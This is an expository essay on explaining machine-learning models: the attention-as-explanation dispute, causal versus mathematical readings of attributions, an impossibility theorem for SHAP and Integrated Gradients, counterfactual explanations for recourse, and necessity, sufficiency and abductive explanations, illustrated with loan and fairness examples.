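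Which inaccuracies matter also depends on what an explanation is for. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares explanation methods with scientific models that deliberately distort their subject. The ideal gas law treats particles as if they did not interact, which does no harm at low pressure and high temperature. To save computation, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while those from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped the assumption. A feature attribution also divides responsibility, so a simplification that is harmless for predicting outputs may be unacceptable for assigning blame. Sullivan finds such failures in the leading attribution methods and in counterfactual explanations, although her analysis is qualitative and does not measure how often these failures occur.

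Even methods that produce similar heatmaps can rest on different ideas of what an explanation is. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares the papers that introduced four gradient-based methods. For plain gradients, an explanation is a fact about the function, which the chain rule recovers. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation defines an explanation as a sum of terms that approximates the output, and its inventors defended it mostly by how good the heatmaps looked. Integrated Gradients explains an input only relative to a reference point, or baseline. Mattioli and colleagues give these differences philosophical labels, from "logical positivist" to "postmodern", and warn that tests designed for one method may be meaningless for another. The labels are debatable, but a method that defines its scores relative to a baseline does answer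 a different question from one that doesn't.

### The experiments on attention

The argument that some explanations of neural networks cannot be causal came out of a dispute about attention. In the text classifiers at issue, earlier layers turn each word *i* into a vector *h*<sub>*i*</sub>. An attention layer then gives each vector a weight α<sub>*i*</sub>, with the weights summing to 1, and the classifier works from the weighted sum

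$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

Researchers often displayed these weights as a heatmap over the text and took a high weight to mean that the word was important, so attention seemed to provide feature attribution with no extra work.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this by changing the attention weights of trained networks. Shuffling the weights at random sometimes had little effect on the output. They then searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output nearly unchanged, and found very different ones for a significant number of texts. In one film review, the original weight was highest on the word "waste" and the adversarial weight was highest on "was", but the predicted rating was the same. They argued that if both sets of weights fit the output equally well, neither explains it.

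Serrano and Smith ran a related test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others and found that the network's decision stayed the same in the vast majority of cases. In some cases they could remove more than 90% of the weights without changing the decision. They still described the results for single weights as tentatively positive.

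Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They showed that a network with equal attention weights on every word did just as well on some of the tasks, so those tasks were of little use for studying attention. They also objected to changing the weights while freezing the rest of the network, because the layers learn to work together. When they instead trained a whole new network to match the original's predictions with different attention weights, they could change the weights much less.

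Later work also complicated the reply. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a network forced to repeat the original's mistakes will probably learn similar patterns and so produce similar attention, which makes the test too easy to pass. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the trained adversary produced different weights for classification tasks but not for question answering or natural language inference.

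Caution about attention has continued since the dispute ended. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why a language model sometimes uses a word after being told not to. Under the conditions that produced most of the failures, the average attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The paper treats attention as a sign of where information is routed, not as direct evidence that the model uses that information.

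### Interventions on weights and on inputs

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, agree with the title of Jain and Wallace's paper but give a different reason, based on Woodward's interventionist account. Their argument has four steps:

1. A causal explanation requires a surgical intervention, which changes one variable while the other relevant variables stay fixed.
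2. Attention is the last part of a larger system and receives its input from the earlier layers, so nobody can change the weights surgically.
3. Without surgical interventions, nobody can establish a causal link between attention and the output.
4. Attention can therefore support only non-causal explanations.

They add that a heatmap may still give readers a sense of understanding, but that the causal explanation it seems to give is unreliable. They recommend that researchers use non-causal theories instead, such as those that explain a phenomenon by a mathematical fact or by showing which details are irrelevant.

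The second step is doubtful. Woodward's conditions, which Buijsman quotes in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, require an intervention to override whatever normally sets the variable and to affect the outcome only through that variable. The intervention must also be independent of causes that affect the outcome in other ways. Replacing the attention weights by hand can meet all these conditions. The earlier layers no longer determine the weights, the vectors *h*<sub>*i*</sub> do not change, and any change in the output comes through the weights.

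Grimsley and colleagues also claim that surgical intervention is impossible when one variable affects another only through intermediate ones, because holding those fixed would block the effect. But Woodward does not require holding fixed the variables that lie between the cause and the outcome. If he did, flipping a switch could never count as an intervention on a lamp, since it also changes the current in the wire.

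In a separate paper, *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, Grimsley accepts that the experimenters could intervene surgically on attention. He now says the problem lies in the rest of the network, which has too many connected nodes for anyone to disentangle. That is a serious obstacle to understanding a network, but it doesn't show that the network has no causal structure, because a programmer can overwrite the value of any node and rerun the later layers.

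A small example shows what the attention experiments do establish. Suppose a network multiplies each word's number by its attention weight, adds up the results, and classifies a review as bad if the total is negative. The numbers are −2 for "waste", −2 for "was" and +1 for "music". The number for "was" is as low as the one for "waste" because earlier layers have passed it information from neighbouring words.

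| Weight on "waste" | Weight on "was" | Weight on "music" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.4 |

The first two rows give different heatmaps but the same output, as in the experiment by Jain and Wallace. The verdict is reversed in the third row, so the weights are still causes of the output. Woodward requires only that some change to a cause would change the outcome, and finding one change that has no effect does not rule that out. The experiments do count against using attention to rank words by importance, partly because a weight on "was" may draw on information from "waste". Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also still applies, since the network might never compute the hand-picked weights for that text.

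The argument is even weaker against input attributions. No earlier layer of the model determines the inputs, and an experimenter can change the income on a form while leaving debt and credit history alone. The hidden layers will respond, but they lie between the input and the output. The closest parallel to attention is a form on which one entry is calculated from others, such as a debt-to-income ratio. Changing the income without updating the ratio makes the form inconsistent, but the program's response to it is still a causal fact.

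The argument does apply to people and their circumstances, where it is harder to change one variable without changing others. *FADO* (2026) separates the two problems by using SHAP to find which features a model relies on and estimating the average effect of intervening in the world to find which features are worth changing.

### Contrast, mechanism and justification

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) cites work that lists contrastive and justificatory explanations among the non-causal types. For contrastive explanation, this conflicts with a well-known condition from the philosopher Peter Lipton, which Mittelstadt and colleagues quote. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Suppose a missed payment on the applicant's file led the model to reject her, and the files it refers to a clerk show no missed payments.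 The missed payment is then a cause that explains why the model rejected her rather than referring her.

A contrastive question need not have a causal answer, though. Suppose a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children. If we ask why she failed rather than succeeded, the answer is that 23 is not a multiple of 3. Buijsman takes this example from the literature on mathematical explanation.

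Yao draws on the philosopher Carl Craver, for whom mechanistic explanation is causal by definition. Craver holds that a mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that they produce the phenomenon, and that the activities are causes in Woodward's sense. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, quote a similar requirement that a mechanistic model must reveal the causal structure behind a phenomenon. They defend a "strongly pluralist stance", on which several types of explanation can be acceptable even for the same phenomenon. One type they discuss, statistical explanation, need not be causal, since it cites the facts that are most informative about how probable an outcome is. Conditional Shapley values are close to this type, because they measure how the expected output shifts as we learn each feature's value.

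Justification is different from all of these. Mittelstadt and colleagues report Biran and McKeown's distinction between explaining how a system arrived at a prediction and justifying why we should believe the prediction is correct. Causes can serve as evidence in a justification. If the lender's model used race, that fact matters to whether the rejection was lawful, but only if a law forbids it. Mattioli and colleagues add that explaining a model does not show that its use is justified, and that people can justify using a tool they cannot explain.

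Yao nevertheless ties all four types to interventions, including role-explanations, where the points of intervention include human oversight and regulation. Adding a human reviewer may well make the use of a model more acceptable. But to say that it does, we need a standard of acceptability, which we cannot get by experimenting on the lender's procedures.

### Models as mathematics

Buijsman argues that, strictly speaking, we should not talk of causes inside a machine-learning model. Training fits a mathematical function to data, and explanation methods are meant to show how that function behaves. A model is also software, which he regards as an abstract specification. The same specification can run on many computers, where electrical charges cause other charges, but the specification itself contains no charges or causes.

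Much of a mathematical explanation of the loan decision would look familiar. It would include the facts that the output is 1 for a high income, high debt and a long history, and 0 for a low income with the same debt and history. Buijsman goes through Woodward's conditions for an intervention and argues that changes to a model's inputs satisfy them once we replace "cause" with a looser notion of dependence. He concludes that the calculations behind attributions, counterfactual explanations and methods borrowed from causal inference can all stay the same.

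Buijsman's view has difficulty accounting for the direction of explanation. We explain an output by its inputs, not the reverse, but an equation has no direction. If a model returns 2*x*, an input of 3 implies an output of 6, and an output of 6 equally implies an input of 3. One proposed answer is that a change in output usually corresponds to many possible changes in input. Buijsman rejects this because counterfactual methods can pick out a unique nearest input for a desired output. His own answer is that software runs in a set order, reading the input before it calculates the output. This works, but it relies on what happens when a computer runs the program, and he accepts that the direction there comes from causation.

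Mathematical explanation is more distinctive when the thing to explain is a limit on every possible model. One of Buijsman's examples concerns three definitions of fairness between two groups: equal rates of positive decisions, equal rates of correct positives and equal rates of correct negatives. Suppose a share *p* of a group would repay a loan, and the model approves a share *t* of those who would repay and a share *f* of those who wouldn't. The group's approval rate is then

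$$pt + (1-p)f$$

If *t* and *f* are the same for groups A and B, the difference between their approval rates is

$$(p_A - p_B)(t - f)$$

The difference in approval rates is zero only if the groups repay at equal rates or if *t* = *f*, in which case the model approves good and bad risks equally often. With repayment rates of 60% and 40%, and a model that approves 90% of good risks and 20% of bad ones, the approval rates are 62% and 48%. No list of feature scores explains why an engineer can't make the model fair by all three definitions, because the reason is the same whatever features she uses. This explanation doesn't get its direction from an order of execution either, and Buijsman concludes that different mathematical explanations probably get their direction from different sources.

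Grimsley doubts mathematical explanation for a different reason. Someone who asks how a classifier tells strawberries from bananas is asking partly about strawberries and bananas, so an account of the network's arithmetic leaves part of the question unanswered. This limits what the mathematics can explain by itself, but causal accounts that describe only the model have the same limit.

### Causes at different levels

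The opposing view is that explanations of models are causal and differ only in the level at which they describe the causes. Buijsman quotes a version by Erasmus and colleagues, who describe both feeding a mammogram into a network and the operations of each layer as causal processes that lead to the diagnosis. On Craver's account, which Yao adopts, a causal explanation need not describe the smallest parts. We can explain what a program does by its instructions without mentioning the electrons whose movement carries them out.

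This is a good answer to the claim that software is too abstract to have causes. The applicant is asking about one rejection, made by a particular computer on a particular day, rather than about a function in general. The entry in the computer's income field was one of the causes of that rejection. The view fits contrastive questions about such events and mechanistic questions about the program that produced them. It fits the fairness theorem badly, because the theorem holds for models nobody has built, and it does not fit justification at all.

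The choice between the causal and the mathematical reading matters very little in everyday work with attributions. Proponents of either reading change an input, run the program again and compare the outputs. Sullivan's framework allows for both, since she holds that a good simplification must keep the factors that make a difference, whether the dependence is causal or mathematical.

Mathematical and causal explanations differ when a program malfunctions. If a memory fault turned an approval into a rejection, the function the lender meant to run would still return 1, for approval, on that application. A mathematical explanation of that function would therefore explain an approval that never happened. Buijsman acknowledges that his treatment applies to a running program only if it has no bugs or malfunctions. An investigator therefore needs the causal history of the actual run, including how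 the data reached the model.

Choosing the wrong kind of causal explanation can do more damage than choosing the wrong philosophy. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) argues that attribution may be enough to tell a patient about a risk, but that a doctor justifying an intervention needs a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation. For example, a hospital would endanger its asthma patients if it used the pneumonia model's negative score for asthma to decide who could do without intensive care.

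## Whether an attribution tells what would happen if a feature changed

Consider a model with one feature, an input of 0 and a baseline that is uniform between −1 and 1. Because there is only one feature, completeness determines its score, which must equal the output at 0 minus the average output over the baseline. If the model returns *x*, both numbers are 0, so the feature scores 0. It also scores 0 if the model returns −*x* or always returns 0. Raising the feature would raise the first model's output, lower the second's and leave the third's unchanged, so nobody could tell from the score which of these would happen.

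Models that have identical outputs near the input can also get very different scores. Suppose a model outputs *x* up to *x* = 0.2 and continues from there in a straight line with slope β. Its average output is 0.16(β − 1), so the score at 0 is 0.16(1 − β).

| Slope beyond 0.2 | Score at input 0 | Effect of raising the feature from 0 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | output rises by 0.2 |
| −4 | 0.8 | output rises by 0.2 |
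| 6 | −0.8 | output rises by 0.2 |

In the last row, the model's output rises everywhere as the feature increases, yet the feature has a negative score. The score is negative because the output at 0 is below the average output, which the steep part of the line pulls up to 0.8. The score is correct as a comparison with the average, but we can't infer from it which way the output would move if the feature changed.

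People use attributions to predict the effect of changing a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the rules that decide which cancer patients may join a clinical trial. The study took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this kind of inference has no general guarantee. In their set-up, a user wants to know how the output of a model *f* responds when feature *j* moves by up to δ from its current value and the other features stay the same. She is deciding between two possible behaviours, *g*⁽⁰⁾ and *g*⁽¹⁾, such as rising and falling. She applies a rule *h* to the attribution Φ(*f*), which gives the probability that she decides for *g*⁽¹⁾.

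Her rule has two success rates. Specificity is the probability that she decides for *g*⁽⁰⁾ when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she decides for *g*⁽¹⁾ when that is true. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst:

$$\mathrm{Spec}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F^{(0)}}\bigl[1-h(\Phi(f))\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F^{(1)}}h(\Phi(f))$$

Here $\mathcal F^{(0)}$ contains all the models that follow *g*⁽⁰⁾ near the input, $\mathcal F^{(1)}$ contains all those that follow *g*⁽¹⁾, and "inf" means the lowest value over the set. The theorem states that, for every rule *h*,

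$$\mathrm{Spec}\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}$$

A user who ignores the model and decides for *g*⁽¹⁾ with a fixed probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ. This guessing already reaches the limit, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better result.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Here, a method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but have not proved it.

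The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline puts some weight outside the interval the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that follow either behaviour inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy the second assumption, because the common ReLU type can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

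The proof works like the table of slopes above. For any behaviour near the input and any target score, one can build a model that uses only feature *j*, follows that behaviour inside the interval and continues as a straight line outside it. Changing the line's slope changes the model's average output on the baseline but not its behaviour inside the interval. By completeness, the score changes too, and some slope gives the target score.

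We can build one such model for *g*⁽⁰⁾ and another for *g*⁽¹⁾, and tilt both until feature *j* scores zero. The other features play no part in either model, so they also score zero. The user sees the same list of zeros in both cases and decides for *g*⁽¹⁾ with the same probability *t*. Her specificity is then at most 1 − *t* and her sensitivity at most *t*, which gives the inequality.

Any method of briefly summarising functions will give some different functions the same summary. The theorem is stronger. For any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart, there are models that differ in exactly that way and have the same attribution.

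But the theorem is about the worst case. A rule could be right about nearly every network that anyone trains and still have a sensitivity of zero, because a single model on which it fails is enough. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that statisticians hold their tests to the same standard, since a test must control its errors for every process that fits the hypothesis. But a bank that trains a network in the usual way isn't looking for the model that would most mislead its customers, so the worst case may not describe the network it gets.

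They also prove a result about averages for very simple models. Take the function *ax*² − *x* at the input 1, with a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 1/2. The slope at the input is 2*a* − 1, which is positive when *a* is above 1/2. The score is *a*/2 − 1, which is positive only when *a* is above 2. If *a* comes from a standard normal distribution, it falls between these values 29% of the time, and the score then has the opposite sign from the slope. In the wider family they study, this happens for between a quarter and a half of the models. However, a normal distribution over *a* is a convenient choice and provides little evidence about which functions training produces.

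### Experiments on trained networks

To test attributions in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues used eight standard data sets. Five were tables covering the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone. The other three contained images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and computed attributions for 20 test inputs.

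They found the right answers by running the networks. For each input and feature, they made 20 copies of the input, changing only that feature, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For the image data, each pixel counted as a feature, and they sampled ten pixels.

One task, recourse, was to say whether raising or lowering the feature gives the higher average output. The rule answered "raise" if the attribution score was above a threshold. The other task was to determine whether the output is sensitive to the feature, as an auditor would want to know about a watermark that the model should ignore. The output counted as sensitive if it varied more than it did in 80% of a comparison sample, and the rule for this task used only the size of the score. Each test was repeated with 40 thresholds.

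SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. On the tables, three local methods (plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over slightly altered copies of the input) did much better in some cases and no better than guessing in others. On the images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables may be simple enough for a gradient to predict their behaviour well a little further from the input.

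Part of the poor result on recourse may come from the rule "positive means raise". In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. A feature with a positive coefficient therefore has a negative score whenever its value is below average, even though raising it would raise the output. If values fall equally often on both sides of the average, the rule does no better than chance, but dividing the score by the difference recovers the coefficient exactly.

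This would also help to explain their finding that Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros, which for the tables was the average input, than with one that set every feature to its minimum. No value can be below the minimum, so the sign of the score is easier to read with that baseline. The problem with signs does not affect the theorem, which allows any rule, or the sensitivity task, where the rule ignored signs.

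The image results have a different weakness, which is that few users ask what would happen if one pixel changed. An auditor looking for a watermark, for example, would treat all its pixels as a group. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features but do not test such groups in their experiments.

### Linear models, small changes and direct queries

The theorem assumes a rich class of models. If a user knows that her model is linear, she can use a SHAP or Integrated Gradients score to calculate the coefficient of any feature whose value differs from the baseline, and that coefficient determines the effect of any change to the feature.

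The theorem does not apply to gradients because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient separates models that respond to a feature from models that hardly respond, with no errors of either kind. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have no such guarantee even for tiny changes, because their scores still depend on how the model behaves at the baseline. The gradient fails for larger changes, as the flat function in the introduction showed.

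Anyone who can run the model can also try the change directly. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether moving a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. She tries *n* random values in that range and reports a dependence if the output moves. If the output changes by at most *L* for each unit of the feature, it cannot have very narrow spikes, and she has a minimum chance of landing on a value where the output has moved. Bilodeau and colleagues give her specificity as 1 and her sensitivity as

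$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With *L* = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.05, each query has a 10% chance of success, so 44 queries give a sensitivity of 99%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. That is feasible for a small network, but the method would be infeasible for thousands of pixels.

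The theorem still holds for models that obey the limit *L* on steepness, so a guarantee for trained networks would need a stronger condition. One possible condition is that the slope hardly varies along the path that Integrated Gradients uses. The method's score for a feature, divided by the feature's distance from its baseline value, is the average slope along that path. If the slope hardly varies, this average is close to the slope at the input, so the score predicts the effect of a small change.

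Researchers can measure how much the slope varies in the kinds of networks companies use. They could then repeat the recourse test with a rule that accounts for the baseline and with features users ask about, and compare the results with those from direct queries that use the same amount of computation. A low error rate across many networks and tasks would show that trained networks rarely resemble the theorem's counterexamples. If the error rate stayed close to that of guessing, the worst case would be typical, and users who want to know the effect of a change would have no reason to compute these scores.

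### Predictions and decisions

An applicant usually cares about the lender's decision, which can depend on different features than the model's prediction does. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) illustrates this with three yes-or-no features, *A*, *B* and *C*, which all equal 1 in the case being explained. The model outputs *A* + *B* + 10*AC* + 10*BC*, and the system decides "yes" if the output is at least 1.

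The output here is 22, and the Shapley values against a baseline of zeros are 6 for *A*, 6 for *B* and 10 for *C*. *C* has the highest score but never affects the decision, because it adds to the output only when *A* or *B* is present, and either of those is already enough for a "yes".

We could instead compute Shapley values for the decision, coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". *C* then scores 0, as it should. But Fernández-Loría and his co-authors show that three different rules give the same scores.

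| The system decides "yes" if | Shapley values of *A*, *B* and *C* | What reverses the "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| *A* or *B* is present | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | removing *A* and *B* together |
| *A* and *B* are both present | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | removing *A*, or removing *B* |
| all three are present, or exactly one of *A* and *B* is present without *C* | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | removing any one of the three |

Under the last rule, *C* scores 0 because its effects cancel out. Adding it to *A* alone or *B* alone changes the decision from "yes" to "no", while adding it when both are present changes the decision from "no" to "yes". In this case, *C* matters as much as the other two, since removing it would reverse the decision.

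The same thing happened with real loan data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues took 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club and trained a model to predict default from twelve features. They simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose risk is above 23%. SHAP, applied to the decision, ranked loan size as the most important feature for all four refusals they examined. They found six sets of changes that would have reversed the refusal for one of those applicants, and 15 for another. Only one set, asking for a smaller loan, appeared in both lists.

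They then restricted the comparison for one applicant to loan size and income. Each feature scored 0.5, and changing either one to its average would have got her the loan. When they made the lender's cut-off 2.5 percentage points stricter, she would have had to change both, but the scores were still 0.5 each. An applicant who saw those scores could not have known whether a smaller loan would be enough.

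Another study concerned a fictitious advertiser that uses Facebook "Likes" to find people over 50. The data covered 587,745 people and 10,822 pages. One 34-year-old, who had liked 64 pages, would have been shown the advertisement. In five runs of SHAP, only Paul McCartney's page ranked in the top three every time. A search for counterfactual explanations took a tenth of a second and found several pages, including McCartney's and Elvis Presley's, any one of which the user could have not liked and so avoided the advertisement. SHAP's rankings varied because it uses sampling, and exact Shapley values would remove this variation. For this user, the ranking became stable with eight times as many samples.

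The last study used a veterans' charity that mails requests for donations. One model predicted whether a household would give, another predicted how much, and the charity wrote to the households with the highest product of the two predictions. For one household, the average size of past gifts appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the charity's decision to write, yet it had a negative SHAP value in the model for the amount. That value explains the predicted amount, not the decision, so the case mainly shows the risk of using a score for one to explain the other. The three rules in the table are better evidence that scores for the decision itself can mislead.

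### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would reverse the decision, which is what these applicants need to know. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define it as a set of features for which replacing all the values changes the decision but replacing only some of them does not. Each replacement value is chosen in advance, for example the population average.

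Wachter and colleagues proposed a widely used alternative that searches over the values as well. For an input *x* and a desired output *y*, it looks for the changed input *c* that minimises

$$\mathrm{loss}(f(c),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{dist}(c,x)$$

The loss is small when the model's output for *c* is close to the desired one, and the distance is small when *c* is close to the original. The number λ sets the balance between them. A later method, DiCE, searches for several counterfactuals at once and favors ones that differ from one another.

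*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a search for counterfactuals and an attribution emphasise different features. A model says "yes" when 0.45*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ is at least 0.5, and both features equal 1. An attribution ranks *x*₁ higher because it has the larger coefficient. But the decision reverses if either *x*₁ falls to 0.88 or *x*₂ falls to 0.49, and the person affected may well find *x*₂ easier to change.

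The central claim of a counterfactual explanation is easy to check, because the explanation comes from running the model on the changed input. One difficulty is that a decision can have many such explanations, and an applicant with 15 of them needs some way to choose. Fernández-Loría and colleagues assign a penalty to changing each feature and search for low-penalty changes first. In the Facebook study, they gave popular pages lower penalties so that people would be more likely to recognise the pages in their explanation.

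The shortest explanation may also be useless as advice. Telling a man that he would not have received a heart-attack warning if he were a woman explains the warning but gives him nothing he can act on. Excluding sex from the features that can change leaves explanations based on daily habits. But someone has to decide how difficult each change is, and a change that is easy for one person may be impossible for another. Even a feasible change can alter other features, so reliable advice also requires knowing how features such as income and debt affect each other.

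Counterfactual explanations depend on the choice of replacement values, much as attributions depend on a baseline. One Lending Club applicant earned $9,065 less than the average. When Fernández-Loría and his co-authors instead compared her with similar applicants who had been approved, she earned $32,568 less than expected, while her loan was about the usual size. Loan size had been a complete explanation by itself under the first comparison, but low income was the only explanation under the second.

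A counterfactual can also be true and still leave out causes. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) distinguishes partial causal understanding (correctly identifying at least one cause of an output) from full understanding (identifying all of its causes and nothing else). He argues that the standard counterfactual approach provides genuine causal information, but not reliably all of it, and he recommends supplementing it with Pearl and Woodward's interventionist account of causes.

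Under the loan rule, an explanation that gives only the smallest change needed to reverse a decision can omit a cause. For the approved applicant with a high income, low debt and a long credit history, that change is a low income. The explanation would omit debt and credit history, although changing both together would also reverse the decision. A complete list of irreducible sets would include that pair, but such lists can become very long when a model has many features.

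### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

Several researchers have tried to combine attribution with counterfactual methods. Mothilal and colleagues use counterfactual searches to test whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient for an output. To test necessity, they let the search change only one feature and count how often this changes the output. To test sufficiency, they hold that feature fixed, let the search change the others, and measure how much this lowers the search's success rate. A high sufficiency score means that the search rarely reversed the decision by changing the other features, but it doesn't prove that no such change exists.

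They ran these tests on 200 inputs from each of three data sets about income and credit. In the German credit data, which have 20 features, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three reversed the decision almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero in two of the data sets. Changing a higher-ranked feature was still generally more likely to reverse the decision than changing a lower-ranked one.

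The comparison with the remaining features is somewhat unfair because it sets one feature against 17 that can all change together. The method also searches for up to eight different counterfactuals for each input, but the most important feature in the Lending Club data, a loan grade, has seven levels and so offers at most six alternatives. Part of the fall in the grade's necessity as the number requested rises therefore comes from this limit. The low sufficiency scores are more informative because they show that the search could usually reverse a decision without changing the top-ranked feature.

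*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposes FANS, a method that uses necessity and sufficiency to define the attribution score. Its motivating example is a model that returns 1 if *x*₁ − *x*₂ is greater than 1 and ignores *x*₃. All three features equal 1, and the baseline is all zeros. Every mixture of input and baseline gives an output of 0, so the usual methods give both *x*₁ and *x*₃ a score of 0. But raising *x*₁ above 2 would change the output, while changing *x*₃ never would.

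FANS scores each feature by combining two probabilities, estimated from inputs close to the real one. The first is the probability that, in cases where disturbing the feature changed the prediction, the prediction would have stayed the same if the other features had been disturbed instead. The second is the probability that, in cases where disturbing the other features changed nothing, disturbing this feature would have changed the prediction. Each probability is weighted by how often its kind of case occurs. Under this test *x*₃ scores 0, and *x*₁ can score more. The paper reports better results than existing attribution methods on six image and graph benchmarks. A user still can't tell from the score which direction to move the feature, or how far.

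### Scores built from counterfactuals

The simplest way to turn counterfactuals into an attribution is to generate several and count how often each feature changes. Mothilal and colleagues found that this ranks features very differently from LIME and SHAP when there are many of them. For 98% of the test inputs in the German credit data, the two features that DiCE changed most often were the ones LIME ranked 13th and 18th.

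Counting the features that a counterfactual changes can give credit to a feature the model never uses. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a model that outputs "yes" if *x*₁ is present together with either *x*₂ or both *x*₃ and *x*₄. The input has six features, all present, and a counterfactual removes the first five. If the removed features share the credit equally, each scores 1/5, even though the model does not use *x*₅. A counterfactual search might change such a feature only to make the altered input look more realistic.

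They instead compute Shapley values with the counterfactual as the baseline. For this model and counterfactual, the values are 7/12 for *x*₁, 3/12 for *x*₂, 1/12 each for *x*₃ and *x*₄, and 0 for *x*₅ and *x*₆. The unused feature now gets no credit, and *x*₁, which the model requires to output "yes", gets the most.

Albini and colleagues prove that the two scores agree if the counterfactuals contain no superfluous changes, meaning that undoing any part of the change restores the original decision. The Shapley value for the decision is calculated by restoring the original feature values one at a time. The first changed feature to be restored brings back the original decision and gets a credit of 1, and the others get 0. Each of the *c* changed features is equally likely to come first, so each scores 1/*c*, which is also its equal share.

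Counterfactual baselines solve only some of the problems with the three decision rules in the earlier table. Under the last rule, removing any one feature reverses the decision, so there are three counterfactuals. Averaging over them gives each feature 1/3, so *C* now gets the credit it lacked before. But "*A* or *B*" and "*A* and *B*" still produce the same scores. Under "*A* or *B*", the only counterfactual removes both features, and each scores 1/2. Under "*A* and *B*", one counterfactual removes *A* and another removes *B*, and each feature again averages 1/2.

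In experiments with tree-based models on three data sets, Albini and colleagues found that ordinary SHAP and its counterfactual variants differed little in the necessity and sufficiency of their top features. Removing superfluous changes affected the count-based scores more. An applicant who wants to know whether she must change one thing or two needs the list of counterfactuals, because averaging them into one score per feature removes that information.

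## Whether an attribution tells which features are enough to fix the decision

An auditor may want to know which entries on a loan application guarantee a rejection, whatever the other entries are. A search for counterfactual explanations, which looks for changes that would reverse the decision, can suggest an answer but cannot prove it. The computer scientists Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang work on methods that can prove it, and they argue that these methods show that the Shapley value is a misleading measure of importance.

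### Sets that guarantee a decision and sets that can change it

Take a model *f* and an input *x*. A set of features *S* is sufficient for the decision *f(x)* if every possible input *z* that agrees with *x* on those features gets the same decision:

$$\forall z:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in S} z_i=x_i\Bigr]\rightarrow f(z)=f(x)$$

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we drop any of its features. We can read it as a rule, such as "if income is low, reject".

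Its counterpart is a set of features *C* whose change can alter the decision. Some input must differ from *x* only within *C* and get a different decision:

$$\exists z:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\notin C} z_i=x_i\Bigr]\wedge f(z)\neq f(x)$$

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call such a set a contrastive explanation if it has no unnecessary features. "Reversing set" is a clearer name here because the contrast is with any other output, not a particular one.

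An explanation with no superfluous features can still be larger than another explanation of the same output, as *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) illustrates with two minimal explanations. Suppose a model outputs "yes" if *A* is present or if *B* and *C* both are. When all three are present, {*A*} and {*B*, *C*} are both abductive explanations.

A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. The sets for two applicants under the loan rule are as follows.

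| Applicant | Abductive explanations | Reversing sets | Irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt, long history (rejected) | {income} | {income} | debt, history |
| High income, low debt, long history (approved) | {income, debt} and {income, history} | {income} and {debt, history} | none |

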